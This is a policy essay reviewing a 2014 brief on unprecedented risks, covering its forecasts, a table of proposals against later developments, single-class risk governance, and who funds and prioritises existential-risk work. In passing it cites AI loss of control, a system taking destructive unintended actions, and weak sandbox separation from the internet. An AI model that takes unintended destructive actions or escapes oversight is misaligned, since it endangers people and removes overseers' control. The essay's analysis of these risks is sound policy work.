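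Artificial general intelligence has advanced fastest. The institute cited a 2012 survey in which leading researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could do most human jobs within two decades. Fourteen of those years have passed, and forecasters now discuss whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. The institute's brief mentioned the two main dangers people discuss today: a small group gaining decisive power, and a system taking destructive actions that nobody intended.

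Two of the four were therefore good choices, one is undecided, and one has mattered much less than the institute feared. The institute also missed the danger of mirror bacteria. This was a serious omission but forgivable, because biologists who had planned to make them hadn't seen the danger either.

The brief's proposals have also had a mixed history. The table lists the closest later development for several of them. It doesn't show that the brief caused any of these developments, most of which probably have other origins.

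| Proposal in 2014 | Closest later development | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Include these risks in horizon scans | The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020 | Academics ran them, and they covered one field |
| Include them in risk registers that look far enough ahead | The US assessment, which looks 30 years ahead | New hazards outside its six headings |
| Commission an independent review, like Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change | The International AI Safety Report | Every technology except general-purpose AI |
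| Give a government body oversight of public money for the riskiest research | The US funding policy of July 2026 | Privately funded research |
| Make DNA makers screen all their orders | US rules for federally funded science | Other customers |
| Test new AI systems in safe virtual environments | Companies' own test environments | Reliable separation from the internet |

Twenty-nine governments backed the International AI Safety Report in 2026, according to Casper and Mindermann, although Tegmark and colleagues had counted 33 a year earlier. A similar review of all emerging technologies could at least have included mirror bacteria.

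### One class of risk or several

The institute also advised governments to treat unprecedented risks as a single class, because these risks can be assessed in similar ways and the sensible responses are often similar. Some participants in the 2008 survey had already suggested preparing for categories of disaster rather than individual types.

The brief's own proposals give a rough test of this advice. The first seven, which aim to learn more and improve governance, could all apply to any dangerous technology. They include paying scientists to report on risks from their own fields, setting up an anonymous contact for safety concerns, and requiring research institutes to insure against catastrophic accidents. Insurance would make a dangerous project more expensive than a safe one with the same benefits, giving institutes a reason to choose the safe one. But four of the nine longer-term proposals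 apply to only one technology, three to biology and one to AI. None is specific to geoengineering or distributed manufacturing.

The advice works for finding dangers and deciding who is responsible for them, but not for designing remedies. Remedies such as screening DNA orders or monitoring an AI's reasoning each address only one kind of danger. Most government agencies deal with particular hazards, so nobody is responsible for a danger that fits none of their categories. An office for the whole class of risks could fill that gap at little cost, but once it had found a danger like mirror bacteria, it would have to hand the analysis to specialists.

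Combining the risks also has a drawback. If officials think of them as one subject, strong evidence about AI may make them too ready to believe a poorly supported claim about another risk, and one false alarm may discredit warnings about the others.

### Who pays, and who chooses

A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 produced both a research agenda and the money to pursue it. Elon Musk attended and signed the letter. Four days after the letter's date, he announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the agenda, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the conference, administered the grants.

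Spending has grown since then, but estimates of the total depend heavily on what they include. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of less than $100 million a year for reducing catastrophic risk from AI dates from 2023, before governments had set up AI safety institutes. Companies also do much work that makes models both safer and easier to sell, and an estimate could include all of this work or none of it.

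Spending on AI safety, whatever the exact figure, is small compared with investment in AI itself. Casper and Mindermann write that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, which means more than about $400 billion. Even if safety spending had grown tenfold since 2023, to $1 billion, it would be at most 0.25% of that.

Spending on biosecurity is even harder to total, because vaccines, hospitals and disease monitoring protect people against both natural and engineered diseases. 80,000 Hours would count only work aimed deliberately at the problem and consider the rest when judging how tractable the problem is. Military agencies are important funders of the underlying science. Wintle and colleagues report that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invested $110 million in synthetic biology in 2014, almost 60% of American funding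 for the field that year. DARPA later funded early research on controlling and reversing unwanted gene editing. But Wintle and colleagues warn that other countries may see defensive work as preparation for attack and respond in kind.

Critics object that a few donors and institutes decide which dangers matter. Kemp and colleagues make this point about philanthropy in the biosciences generally, and they list such philanthropy among the issues most relevant within five years. Donors don't need a public mandate and avoid much of the oversight that comes with government money. They may also reduce the variety of ideas if they support only a small range of researchers.

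The people who set priorities for existential risks overlap a good deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2014 brief, helped recruit participants for the 2020 scan, and contributed to the Singapore agenda of 2025. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote the 2015 agenda with Daniel Dewey and helped lead both Singapore meetings. The three-factor framework began at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has also been a major donor to 80,000 Hours. Agreement among these groups' reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reports.

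One reply is that private donors pay for this work because others won't. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that philanthropists can give long-term support to subjects that governments usually neglect. 80,000 Hours argues that someone who cares about a problem ten times as much as the average person should expect to do about ten times as much good, by their own standards, by working on it, because other people will have left the best opportunities untaken. It regards future generations as the clearest example. On this view, there are few funders because most people neglect these risks, and more people should contribute.

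This explains why the donors pay, but it doesn't show that they have chosen the right dangers. Doing ten times as much good "by their own standards" won't persuade someone with different standards that they chose well. 80,000 Hours accepts this and invites readers with other values to define scale differently.

The priorities chosen by a wider group are better evidence. The 2026 meeting in Singapore had participants from 13 countries, including staff of Chinese and American AI companies and several governments. At least seven of the more than 100 contributors came from the Future of Life Institute, a small share. The group still gave high priority to biological weapons and loss of control, which makes it less likely that these were just the preoccupations of a few donors. It also gave prominence to sexual abuse images and harm to vulnerable users, which the 2014 brief hadn't mentioned.

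Adding more people is not enough to prevent blind spots. The 2020 scan had more participants than its predecessor, from many more countries, but it still missed mirror bacteria. Kemp and colleagues say that it under-represented industry, policymakers and local communities, and that most respondents came from richer countries. The scientists who saw the danger in 2024, some of whom had hoped to create mirror life themselves, knew enough about the technology to see how it might work and were willing to spend time looking for reasons to give it up.
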